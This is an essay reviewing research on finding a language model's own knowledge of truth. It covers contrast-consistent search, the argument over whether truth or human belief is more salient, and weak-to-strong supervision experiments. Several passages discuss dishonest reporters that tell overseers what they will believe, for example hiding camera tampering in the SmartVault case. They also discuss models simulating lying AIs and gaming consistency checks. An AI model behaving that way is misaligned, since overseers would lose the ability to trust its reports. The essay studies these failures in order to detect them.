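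Christiano's question concerns the length of the simplest decoder, one of the five measures of salience. An invented example shows how the answer could change as models improve. Suppose a decoder that works out what minimizes the loss takes 300 bits to describe, while a decoder that reports the truth takes 50 bits, plus 40 for each subject whose knowledge the model stores in a separate format. The truth decoder is shorter if there are six such subjects (290 bits) but longer if there are seven (330 bits). Christiano saw little reason to expect that a model that understands things people don't would represent English sentences about those things in a very simple way. Burns similarly worried that a model's superhuman knowledge might not connect to language at all.

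Christiano thought that if truth does correspond to a single direction, honest answering is much simpler than almost any way of cheating. But he thought a probe trained on human labels with a penalty for complexity would then find that direction too. He concluded that how simply a model represents truth matters more than whether researchers use labels, and that label-free methods are mostly useful as a check on other methods. Burns replied that he hoped to combine simplicity with enough other properties that only truth would satisfy them all.

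Christiano and Burns also read the existing results differently. Contrast-consistent search closed part of the gap between asking a model directly and training a probe on correct labels. Christiano thought closing only part of it would look like a failure if the labeled probe just reported honest answers, but the labels also teach the probe the task, so the gap is hard to interpret. He was not surprised that activations contain features similar to what the model is about to output, while Burns was surprised that a method could find them without labels.

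Each gave a probability, but for different propositions.

- Burns put about 75 to 80% on his claim that a superhuman model will represent the truth of statements that people cannot judge, or that developers will easily be able to make it do so. Most of this probability came from the second half. Taken literally, that leaves less than 40% for a model that developers have not modified.
- Christiano gave better than even odds that reporting the truth is simpler to decode than minimizing the loss, at least for some time past human level. When he looked at what would have to go wrong for every approach of this kind to fail, it seemed far-fetched to him.

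Burns guessed that Christiano was at about 60% on the first proposition, and was not sure how much they disagreed. Neither figure is the probability that truth will be more salient than human belief. Burns's proposition could be true even if human belief is easier to find in the model than truth. Christiano's comes closer because it compares truth with the answer that human labels reward.

### How many truth-like features there are

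Burns expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently. For almost any text, it is useful to compute whether a statement is true and whether a person would think so, but it is rarely useful to compute whether Bill Gates would think so unless the prompt asks about him. Burns imagined that researchers would have to choose among two to eight candidate features, which takes one to three bits of information. Even 1,024 candidates, or ten bits, seemed manageable to him.

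One commenter argued that the number could be far larger. Suppose the activations have d entries and the model stores d facts, each in its own entry. A statement of the first fact puts 1 in the first entry, its negation puts −1 there, and all other entries are 0. Now take a linear probe in which each weight is either c or −c. It outputs σ(c) or σ(−c) for a statement and the other value for its negation. The two add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero. The confidence loss is σ(−c)², about 0.00004 when c is 5. This holds for any choice of signs, so there are 2ᵈ truth-like directions.

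With three facts there are eight directions. Four of them are enough to show the problem.

| Earth orbits the Sun | People use only ten percent of their brains | Bats are blind | Whose answers these are |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | False | An informed person's |
| True | True | True | Those of someone who believes both myths |
| True | True | False | Those of someone who believes only the brain myth |
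| False | True | False | Nobody's in particular |

All eight have the same loss. The commenter did not expect a real model to give every fact its own entry, but thought it might well encode groups of facts, such as those that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. Late in training, when truth becomes useful for prediction, the model could select the right combination of groups instead of building a new feature for truth. The model would also have many directions that are only approximately truth-like.

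Another researcher replied that the number of features cannot grow exponentially with the size of the activations, because a model has to store its features in its parameters, and the number of parameters grows roughly as d² log d for activations with d entries. The commenter answered that in the construction, "feature" has a different sense and means any direction with a low loss, whether or not the model uses it. A label-free search finds directions of this kind. Requiring that the model use a direction might rule out most of them, but the commenter did not know how to state the requirement.

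The reply gives a reason to think that few of these directions are important in the model, which bears on salience, but it does not answer the objection to the consistency loss. That objection is also more serious the more separate groups the facts fall into. With g groups there are 2ᵍ directions, so Burns's limit of ten bits corresponds to ten groups. If all facts share one direction, only truth and its opposite remain. Most of the objection would therefore not apply to a model that represented truth uniformly across subjects, but the evidence for uniformity is mixed.

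Farquhar and colleagues had another reason to expect many truth-like features. Language models can represent a large number of features, and those for superstitions and for the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would all help to predict internet text. Burns answers that a model computes most of these features only when they are relevant to the text. The experiments with Alice do not refute this answer, because Alice appeared in every prompt.

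In one of these experiments, Farquhar and his co-authors showed Chinchilla a series of texts that Alice had sorted by topic. She sorted them correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. The researchers then trained probes on new texts that she had not sorted. Almost half the probes from contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting point, gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. The other label-free methods stayed accurate even on companies. So a character's opinion can become salient without anyone stating it, though the prompt still described Alice.

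The same researchers looked for a case that did not involve a character. They built a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and checked whether the probes would pick up those beliefs. They found many probes that were inconsistent with one another and had low accuracy. After the experiment, the researchers were less confident that label-free probes can find other people's beliefs in this way, though most were still 90 to 95% confident and one was 75% confident.

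### Listing the candidates

Burns suggested finding one truth-like feature, then searching for another that has a low loss and is uncorrelated with the first, and so on until none remain. But if truth and human belief agree on 90% of questions, their correlation is 0.8 when every statement is counted together with its negation. If the search found human belief first, requiring the next feature to be uncorrelated with it would exclude the truth. The search would have to allow strong correlations and look for features that differ on a small number of questions.

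Farquhar and his co-authors proved two results about how many candidates there could be in such a search. The first is that for any assignment of yes or no to the questions, even a random one, some probe reproduces it with the lowest possible loss. For each question, the probe gives a probability of 1 to whichever statement, "Yes" or "No", matches the assignment, and 0 to the other.

The second result covers probes that are less than certain. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" statement 0.9 and the "No" statement 0.2, so that it answers yes. Subtracting both numbers from one gives 0.1 and 0.8, and the answer becomes no. Doing this on the right set of questions can turn the probe's answers into any other set of answers without changing the loss. The proof uses a corrected version of the loss, because the original unintentionally favors low probabilities. The original loss is 0.05 for the first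 pair of numbers and 0.02 for the second.

Farquhar and colleagues noted that their proofs show the probes exist, but not that they are linear or that training will find them. The probe that training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the optimizer. The researchers complained that nobody had given a reason why these should favour knowledge.

They then showed that training does find some of these unwanted probes. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half of a set of film-review prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Every label-free method fell to 50% accuracy on whether a review was positive, no better than guessing. The clustering and principal-component methods mostly detected which word had been added, as did many of the 50 runs of contrast-consistent search, some with perfect accuracy.

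The researchers later explained that a probe can detect "Banana" and still have a low consistency loss only by combining the word with the label, "positive" or "negative", that each statement assigns to the review. A probe that responded to the word alone would give both statements about a review the same probability, because both end in the same word.

| Word at the end | Output for "positive" | Output for "negative" | Resulting answer |
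|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Shed | 0 | 1 | No |

Subtracting each group's average activation doesn't remove this combination. Removing such combinations on purpose would defeat the method, because the feature it is meant to find, whether the label matches the review's sentiment, is also one of them.

A probe can use the combination of the two facts only if the model encodes it along a separate direction. The researchers guessed that models do this because it lets later layers compute any yes-or-no function of the two facts. Another researcher found this implausible as a general rule, because a probe trained only on texts ending in "Banana" would then tend to fail on texts ending in "Shed", and probes don't usually fail like that. The first researchers agreed that their guess might not hold in general and called it speculation.

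The consistency loss may also contribute little to the method's results. The top principal component is computed without it, but Farquhar and colleagues found that it usually gave the same answers as contrast-consistent search, more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would. In 2023 Scott Emmons calculated from the original paper's results that the principal component was 97 to 98% as effective as contrast-consistent search. Most of the method's accuracy seems to come from the statement pairs. Burns's argument therefore holds only if truth is one of the most prominent features in a superhuman model, not merely one of the consistent ones.

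### Choosing between the last candidates

Burns thought that if researchers reduced the list to a few features, they could pick out the model's own belief without labels. He proposed using questions on which the model has an opinion but people do not to separate that belief from a feature for what people would say.

A capable model might also represent what a dishonest AI would say, which is harder to tell apart from the model's own knowledge. Burns proposed looking at the questions on which the two features disagree. On these the dishonest AI is lying, and a model that simulates a liar convincingly has to keep track of when the liar is lying. The disagreements should therefore be easier to predict from the internal states behind the dishonest answers than from those behind the honest ones. The test would not work for a simulated person who is sincerely wrong, because that person does not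 know which of their answers are wrong.

Logic can settle one of the remaining bits, namely which end of a direction means "true". Burns and colleagues pointed out that if half of all statements are true, only a quarter of random pairs joined by "and" are true, so the rarer label must be "true". Human belief also passes this test, at least for people who reason correctly about "and", so the test does not help separate belief from truth.

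Canavan and colleagues describe two other approaches. One is to find candidates on hard questions without labels, then use labeled easy questions to pick the truthful one. This could remove many unwanted features, such as political leaning, but it would not separate truth from the opinion of a well-informed person, because the two agree on easy questions. The other is to combine several different predictors, since one of them might correspond to the truth.

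The commenter who proposed the many directions also suggested a way to avoid choosing among them. A supervisor could treat an action as suspicious if any consistent and salient view would classify it differently from obviously good actions. If the model's own belief is among those views, the test would catch every action the model knows to be bad, but it would also raise some false alarms. With exponentially many directions, however, almost any action would differ from the good ones under at least one view. The commenter accepted that the method would have to exclude irrelevant views without excluding the truth.

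The Google DeepMind researchers also expected a superhuman model to simulate other superhuman agents, including near copies of itself that are wrong about a single point. A model might do this often, because considering what would follow if one were wrong is a useful way to reason. A test using questions that people cannot answer would not distinguish the model's beliefs from those of such a copy. The researchers thought it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from their picture of other agents' knowledge, but they could not find a property that would reveal this. They were more than 95% confident that contrast-consistent search would not directly help with alignment, and 70% confident of the same for similar methods.

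### Are a smarter system's own beliefs more coherent?

Another reader of Burns's argument suggested checking implications as well as negations. Someone who accepts A, and accepts that A implies B, should also accept B. In terms of probabilities,

p(B) ≥ p(A) + p(A → B) − 1

and any shortfall measures incoherence. The reader assumed that a more intelligent system is more consistent, so that a superhuman model's own beliefs would pass more of these tests than its picture of what people believe. Researchers could use the tests to choose between two candidate features, or could add them to the loss.

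A is the claim "people use only ten percent of their brains", and B is the claim "most brain injuries do no harm". The probabilities below are invented.

| Whose beliefs | p(A) | p(A → B) | p(B) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A typical believer in the myth | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| A thorough believer in the myth | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 |

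The test catches the typical believer, who has never connected the myth with what everyone knows about brain injuries, but misses the thorough believer, who has worked out what the myth implies and accepts it. Adding more rules of logic doesn't help, because 20 logically independent statements can be labeled true or false in 1,048,576 ways, all of which obey the rules.

A false worldview can also be well informed. A model trained on nineteenth-century physics can simulate an astronomer who believes in Newton's laws. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than those laws predict from the known planets. If the astronomer accepts both the observation and the laws, the implication test finds a conflict. In 1859, Urbain Le Verrier made his beliefs consistent again by proposing an undiscovered planet closer to the Sun, though no such planet exists.

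The reader's argument therefore has to rest on how much computation consistency takes. A model uses its own beliefs in many of its predictions, so it benefits from removing contradictions among them. Keeping an imaginary world consistent takes extra computation, much as lying consistently is harder than telling the truth. A good simulation of an ordinary person also has to reproduce that person's contradictions. This is a reason to expect the model's own beliefs to score better than its picture of the average author. The advantage would be smaller over its picture of a careful expert, and there might be none over its picture of a near copy of itself.

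The assumption that intelligence brings coherence is also doubtful. Computing consistent probabilities for a large set of statements is so hard that the DeepMind researchers thought it easier to build a superintelligence that could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else than one with mostly coherent beliefs. But the reader's argument only requires a superhuman model's own beliefs to contain fewer contradictions than the best human expert's. The implication test could then tell the two sets of beliefs apart, provided that the expert's contradictions appeared among the statements that researchers chose to check.

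## The argument that the model of human belief stays prominent

Burns expects a model's picture of the world to become easier to find as the model becomes more capable. But the model's picture of people improves at the same time, which is why other researchers expect human belief to stay at least as prominent. Their case is strongest when it combines four premises:

1. More capable models predict people better, including their mistakes.
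2. Training on human ratings favours answers that the raters believe, and the human-belief model already predicts which answers those are.
3. A human worldview is coherent enough to pass consistency checks.
4. Translating a model's knowledge into human terms may get harder as the model grows, while predicting what a person would say need not.

If all four are true, a method that returns the most prominent truth-like feature will probably return human belief, and this becomes more likely as models improve.

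The premise about prediction is the least controversial. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) themselves expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an early experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and viewers who thought it had grasped the ball rated it well. A model of what the viewers believed would predict these ratings better than a model of where the hand was.

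Someone who has worked out everything a myth implies can pass any test of logic. Christiano and colleagues apply this point to checks that compare a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose people run the SmartVault's predictor on thousands of robberies and look for odd patterns in the reporter's answers. A dishonest reporter then has to give answers that look consistent in every comparison people can make. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some strategy for this always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They also think the strategy could take little computation, because it depends mostly on how people think and not on how much the predictor knows. But they consider this argument far from conclusive, and some consistency check might still make honest answers much easier to compute than dishonest ones.

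A model's own knowledge is also coherent, helps to predict text, and earns good ratings wherever people can check the answers, so none of this shows that human belief is more prominent than truth. Which one is more prominent depends heavily on whether translation gets harder as models grow.

### Why a translator may grow when a simulator does not

Christiano and colleagues model the person and the predictor as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables, such as "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "the camera shows a diamond", linked by probabilities. A human simulator has to contain the person's whole net, a procedure for drawing conclusions from it, and a way to extract what the person sees. A direct translator only has to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. If the predictor is small, the translator is probably simpler, so a penalty on complexity would favour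 honest answers.

However, the simulator's complexity depends only on the person, while the translator's can grow with the size of the predictor, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to that growth. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor tracks solid bodies, the translator can count the ones shaped like people. If it tracks molecules, the translator also has to define which groups of molecules make up a body, and atoms or fields would require further definitions. Christiano and colleagues don't find this example particularly realistic, and they point out that the physical world has only finite complexity. They worry more about predictors whose inner workings don't correspond to anything people would recognize as a concept.

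Invented numbers can illustrate how the comparison could reverse. Suppose a translator always needs 0.1% as many parameters as the predictor, and a simulator built from scratch needs 50 million.

| Parameters in the predictor | In the translator | In the simulator | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 million | 50 million | Translator |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 50 million | Translator |
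| 100 billion | 100 million | 50 million | Simulator |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 50 million | Simulator |

Unlike the vault's predictor, a language model has already built a model of human belief in pretraining, so a simulator only has to locate it. If that takes 100,000 parameters, the simulator is simpler at every size in the table. But pretraining also links the language model's concepts to human words, so a translator may need far less than 0.1%. These links help most with things that people have written about and least with knowledge that the language model has worked out for itself, which is where a superhuman model would be most useful.

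Christiano and colleagues were looking for a training method that works however far models scale, so they rejected any method for which they could imagine a failure. Their examples show only that translation could become the more complex option. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

### The simulator needs a world model too

One reply is that a simulator must also understand the world. Predicting what a viewer will conclude from a film of a robbery requires some knowledge of rooms, diamonds and thieves. How much this helps the translator depends on where the simulator gets its world model.

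If the simulator uses a copy of the person's world model, that copy may take many parameters, but the number is fixed and already included in the table's 50 million. If AI assistants keep teaching people, the number can grow, because the simulator has to keep up with what they learn. But the assistants may share most of their parameters with the predictor, so simulating the people they teach may take few parameters beyond the predictor's. There may also be a limit to what people could work out, even with help.

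The translator has a better chance under a penalty on running time than under a penalty on complexity. The simulator has to work out what the person would believe about the situation to answer even one question, whereas the translator may be able to reuse conclusions from the predictor. The translator can be simpler than the simulator by at most the size of the person's world model, but its advantage in running time can grow with the available computing power. Christiano and colleagues are therefore more hopeful about penalizing computation, although they describe cases where this fails too.

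In one case, the training questions are too easy for the simulator's extra work to matter. Harder questions don't necessarily help. For example, an encrypted message would be almost impossible for either the simulator or the translator to read.

In the other example, the reporter can determine what people will believe before it can determine what is true. A robber tampers with the vault's camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has worked out that the camera is compromised, it can conclude that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will steal it. A reporter that saves time by answering as soon as it can determine either the truth or what people will believe reports that the diamond is safe. Predicting human belief takes less computation here than finding the truth, even though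 the simulator and the translator use the same predictor.

The reply is strongest if the simulator predicts what people believe by first working out what is true. People are right about most everyday matters, so an efficient way to predict their beliefs is to start from the model's own view and adjust for what they have probably missed. The simulator then contains a translator, and reporting the truth takes one step fewer than reporting human belief. Christiano and colleagues suggest that researchers might be able to extract the translator from the dishonest reporter. It is plausible that the simulator works this way for beliefs that people form by observing the world, but less plausible for beliefs that they pick up from one another. For example, a model can use no neuroscience at all and still predict how many people believe the myth that we use only ten percent of our brains.

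### Better raters and gradual training

Labels from better-informed people don't necessarily separate the translator from the simulator. Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault operator who tries to fool people watching the camera footage. The camera has 100 software flaws that someone could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them, while an observer considers three others and concludes that all is well. If the operator supplies the labels, a simulator of the observer gets them wrong. But a simulator that checks all 100 flaws gets them right, so it fits the data as well as the translator does. It fails only when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

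The Alignment Research Center makes a similar point about a proposal to train a model on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it will learn to report the truth. The model might instead learn to predict what an evaluator somewhat better than any in the training data would say. If that evaluator can still miss some kinds of tampering, the model's reports can miss them too.

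Another proposal that the center reviewed is to train a series of predictors, each slightly stronger than the last, and adapt the reporter a little each time. Translation may be the simplest way to answer at the start, and updating an existing translator should then be easier than replacing it with a simulator. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest because it needs only small updates.

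This fails if a predictor acquires a new way of making predictions. The center's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, so one can make predictions by updating every cell or by tracking the gliders. A predictor that has always used cells might start to average in a few predictions based on gliders. The old translator doesn't cover gliders, and adding a simulator of human answers may be simpler than adding a second translator. The center expects this to produce mixed reporters, which translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate human answers for the rest, depending on how the predictor represents the knowledge. A language model's reporter could similarly report the model's knowledge on topics stored in a familiar form and repeat human opinion on others. Its accuracy on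 questions that people can check would not reveal this.

Other contestants proposed identifying a simulator by testing whether its activations help predict people. Researchers would train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, including how unsure people are about their answers, and penalize the reporter if the predictions were good. The center objected that a simulator could be so scrambled that nobody could adapt it to any other task. That is a serious problem if researchers train a reporter against the test. It seems less serious for label-free methods that search a model that has only been pretrained, because ordinary pretraining doesn't reward scrambling.

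### Weak supervisors and strong students

These arguments concern what could happen, not what happens in real models as they grow. The first evidence on the trend came from OpenAI, where Burns was by then working. Burns and colleagues could not supervise a superhuman model, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman model. For each task they took three steps:

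- They fine-tuned the small model, usually on correct labels, and had it label new examples. It made mistakes, so these weak labels contained errors.
- They fine-tuned the large model, called the student, on the weak labels.
- They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to measure the best it could do (the ceiling).

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

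PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copies its supervisor exactly recovers none of it. Like the reporter, the student can either do the task or predict what its supervisor would say.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest.

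| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language: 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | A term in the loss that rewards confidence |
| Chess: find the best first move in a puzzle | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 40% when the two models were similar in size | Passing the labels up through two models of intermediate size |
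| Reward modeling: predict which chatbot response people preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Training the student to predict the text of the conversations first |

When GPT-4 was trained on language-task labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 (a 2019 model), it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. Larger student models recovered more of the gap on language tasks, but in chess, larger students of the same supervisor recovered less.

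With unlimited data, a student trained on weak labels should end up copying its supervisor perfectly. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy on reward modeling often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the best moment recovered about five percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct labels. In many cases, students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have shared some of the supervisors' mistakes.

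When the supervisor was wrong, however, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller students did. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because larger models have more capacity to fit the supervisor's errors, and the researchers had trained them to imitate the supervisor without stopping early. They suggested that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when the data are limited.

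The confidence term increased this tendency to disagree. It rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases the student then agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. When the two models were close in size, the term sometimes made results worse.

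The term strengthens whatever the student already predicts. It worked on these tasks because GPT-4's own predictions were more accurate than its supervisor's labels. If a student's own prediction on a disputed question were the popular answer, the term would strengthen that answer. These results show that a strong model can keep its own predictions when trained on poor labels, but they don't show that those predictions come from its own knowledge rather than from its model of human belief.

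Burns and colleagues also measured how easily a linear probe could find the correct answers in the student's final activations. They averaged the results over a subset of the language tasks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on correct labels, with no fine-tuning of the model | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe trained on correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

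Fine-tuning on flawed labels made the true answers easier to decode, closing 60% of the gap between the original probe and full fine-tuning. Researchers might therefore use weak labels to make a concept more prominent and then look for it with a simpler method. The probe that reached 78% still needed correct labels, though, so the result does not show that a label-free method would have found the same direction. The study also did not measure whether the supervisor's opinion became easier to decode. If it did, the truth could have become less prominent relative to that opinion, even though it became easier to decode.

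### Errors that people make

Burns and colleagues warn that their set-up may make it artificially hard for the student to copy its supervisor's errors, a problem they call imitation saliency. GPT-4 was pretrained to predict human writing, but not explicitly to predict the answers of small models. A superhuman student supervised by people would already have a detailed model of how they think and where they go wrong, so it could fit their mistakes with little extra learning. The researchers tested several kinds of artificial error and found that students recovered more of the performance gap when the errors were harder to imitate. The confidence term could help even when the errors were easy to imitate. They also note that the tasks may have appeared in the pretraining text in some form, which would make the right answers easier to elicit.

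The older results on *TruthfulQA* concern errors that do appear in the pretraining text. Larger models were generally less truthful on those questions, whereas Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of a small model's errors. One would expect this contrast if the models had learned to predict people but not small models. The comparison is rough, because Lin and colleagues looked at what models write without fine-tuning. A better score from a recent model would not show that the trend has reversed, because the questions and correct answers have been public since 2021 and newer models may have learned the answers from the published test.

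Reward modeling gives more direct evidence about human judgement, because its correct answers are the preferences of human raters. Large models trained on these preferences predicted them better than small models trained the same way, which fits the premise that more capable models predict people better. Yet students recovered the least from weak labels on this task. If a pretrained model represented human judgement more prominently than anything else, labels that roughly matched human preferences should have been enough to bring it out. They were not, although training on the conversations first raised the recovered share by about 10 to 20%. But a preference between two chatbot responses depends on taste as well as belief, so a model could find that preference hard to predict and still represent very clearly which facts people accept.

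The students had also undergone only pretraining, not the later training on human ratings in the second premise. The study therefore provides some evidence on how the trend changes with model size, but very little on how it changes with training for human approval. Burns and colleagues suggested comparing their results with an experiment in which eight- or nine-year-old children supervise a strong model. Children make human mistakes, and adults can check their answers.

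### Using the rater's mistaken beliefs

A good model of human belief can also be useful, provided that researchers know which part of the system it is. Lang and Forré show how it could help them to learn what people want from ratings that contain mistakes. A rating, they point out, applies to what the rater believes happened. They assume that a rater evaluates an outcome by adding up how much she likes each of its features:

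Value of behaviour ξ = Σ λ(ξ, ω) · R(ω)

Rating of observation o = Σ ε(o, ω) · R(ω)

Both sums run over the features ω, and R(ω) is how much the rater likes a feature. λ(ξ, ω) is how strongly the feature is present in reality, and ε(o, ω) is how strongly the rater believes it is present. Anyone who knows the rater's beliefs can work out what she likes from the ratings, and then calculate the value of what really happened.

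Lang and Forré give an example in which a rater evaluates computer code and misses a vulnerability. A simplified version, with invented ratings, uses two programs.

| Program | What it really contains | What the rater believes it contains | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valid code with a vulnerability | Valid code with a vulnerability | −2 |
| B | Valid code with a vulnerability | Valid code | 3 |

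The two programs have the same features, so their ratings seem to contradict each other. But if the rater missed the vulnerability in program B, then B's rating implies that she values valid code at 3, and A's rating implies that she values a vulnerability at −5. The true value of program B is then −2.

If she had rated only program B, we could not infer from her rating how she values vulnerabilities. Any value would fit, even a positive one, and a system trained on a positive value would learn to put vulnerabilities into its code. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ratings leave no such ambiguity about the value of any possible behaviour. One sufficient condition is that the features of everything that can happen are weighted sums of the features the rater has believed she was seeing. This condition can hold even if she overlooks the vulnerability in program B, as long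 as she notices one elsewhere.

The ambiguity also shrinks if the learner knows what the rater could not possibly care about. In another example, a hand moves around a grid of four squares to press a button. The rater sees the grid only from below, so a vertical move looks the same to her as no move. Her ratings cannot rule out that she values a press differently in two mirror-image positions, but they are enough to determine what she wants if the learner assumes that orientation doesn't matter to her.

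In practice, nobody can write down exactly what a rater believes. Lang and Forré prove that a richer model can be used instead, provided that it is complete and can express everything the rater's own concepts and beliefs could express. They propose building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. In support, they cite work with sparse autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into features people can interpret. The proposal is theoretical, and they leave experiments to future work.

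The method also requires knowing what really happened, including the vulnerability that the rater missed. When the behaviour is too complicated for people to check, that information has to come from the model's own knowledge. A researcher who mistook the model's prediction of the rater's beliefs for the model's own knowledge would conclude that program B has no vulnerability and again give it a value of 3.

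## What next-token prediction rewards: the author's beliefs or the world

Burns expects a model to predict text better if it understands the world better, and his critics expect the same of understanding people. Both are right to some extent, and for simple questions one can calculate how much each kind of knowledge lowers a model's loss.

### From the world to the page

Most text about the world reaches a model by way of somebody's beliefs. Something happens, an author forms a belief about it, and the author writes down what she believes:

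world (W) → author's belief (B) → text (T)

In this chain the world affects the text only through the belief, so

P(T | B, W) = P(T | B)

Information about the truth doesn't improve a model's predictions if the model already represents the author's beliefs accurately. A writer who is certain that bats are blind will write that they are, even though bats can see. Usually, though, the model has to infer the author's beliefs, and information about the truth helps with that to the extent that authors' beliefs are accurate.

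Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand, and an author who is about to write down the answer she believes. A predictor that knows nothing else gives each answer a probability of one half. Its loss is one bit, the unit that comes from taking logarithms to base 2. A predictor that knows the correct answer, and knows that authors are right with probability q, can give the correct answer a probability of q. Its average loss is then

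H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

so knowing the truth saves 1 − H(q) bits. Knowing the author's belief saves the whole bit, whatever q is.

| How authors arrive at the answer | Chance that they are right | Bits saved by knowing the truth | Bits saved by knowing the author's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| They guess | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| They rely on general knowledge | 80% | 0.28 | 1 |
| They report a measurement | 99% | 0.92 | 1 |

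Pretraining rewards a superhuman model for knowledge that no person has only if that knowledge helps to predict something that a person or a machine wrote down. If nobody writes about a question, there is no text about it to predict, so knowing the answer does not lower the loss.

Knowing the truth also reduces the loss by 0.28 bits when authors are wrong 80% of the time, such as on a quiz of common misconceptions. The predictor gets this reduction by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.2. So training can reward a model for working out the right answer even when the text it has to predict is wrong.

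The chain is a simplification. Novelists and liars write things they don't believe, which adds steps between the world and the text. A weather station's log involves no belief, and a predictor that knows the temperature can predict the entry exactly.

### When authors observe and when they copy

When many people write about the same fact, what next-token prediction rewards depends partly on how they came to believe it. Suppose 100 people independently check the answer to a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. Predicting all their answers takes about 73 bits, one for the fact and 0.72 for each person's possible error. Knowing the fact in advance saves only one bit, because a predictor could soon work it out from the answers. After eight people have said yes and two have said no, the odds that the correct answer is yes are 4,096 to 1. Saving any of the other 72 bits requires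 predicting which people will make mistakes.

A model that had only stored "80% of people say yes" would predict these 100 answers just as well without knowing the truth. The truth becomes more useful when people observe the world and different kinds of text depend on the same fact. In the invented example of the mill-town flood, the burial register, the mill's payroll, the hospital ledger and the dates on the headstones all depend on who died. One list of the dead helps to predict all of them, while a record of what people say about the death toll predicts only what people say.

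When people copy one another, the common cause of their answers is whatever they copied. Suppose the 100 people check nothing and repeat one source, which is right 80% of the time, and each of them misremembers it 5% of the time. Knowing what the source claimed now reduces the predictor's total loss on their answers by almost one bit, while knowing the truth reduces it by only 0.28 bits. Once the predictor knows the source's claim, knowing the truth doesn't improve its predictions. For example, many people who have never seen a brain scan say that we use only ten percent of our brains. The myth explains why they give the same figure, so a predictor has to model it.

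If 11 people check a claim independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 99% of the time. If all 11 repeat one source, the majority is right only about as often as the source. A model can therefore become more accurate than any single author by pooling what authors say, but pooling doesn't remove mistakes they share.

Human writers agree on some facts and on some myths, so learning both helps a model predict their text. The probe directions for truth and for a past era's beliefs are nearly perpendicular, which suggests that a model can store the two separately, but not that either is easier to find without labels.

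### Agents, simulators and predictors

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an author as having beliefs and desires, forming an intention to communicate something, and putting that intention into words. The model is given only the words, but Andreas argues that models sometimes infer parts of the author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these inferences then influence what the models write. For example, to continue a text by someone with the rare belief that rutabagas are sentient, a model must predict what else that person believes.

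Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had one author, who was not identified. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each.

- Of the articles the trained network wrote, 31% were consistent with a type A author and 33% with a type B author. The rest were consistent only with type O.
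- From the network's internal state at the fifth token, a linear classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy.
- When Andreas started the network from the average state for type A articles, it wrote type A propositions 89% of the time.

This experiment found a model of the author in the network but no model of the world. Nothing in the toy world affects which propositions an author writes, so learning which of them are true would not have helped the network predict the text.

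Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment on real text by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. One neuron came to track whether a review was positive, and its value predicted with 92% accuracy whether reviewers had rated films highly or poorly. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. This is again a model of the author, because the neuron tracks the reviewer's attitude, whether or not the product deserved it.

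Andreas concludes that a model trained on the writing of people with incompatible beliefs has no beliefs as a whole, and that only the individual authors it models in context have them. His encyclopedia supports this conclusion, but real authors, unlike the encyclopedia's, disagree about many things while living in the same world. The facts can still be the simplest explanation of why a surveyor, a bus timetable and a novelist all put a town in the same place.

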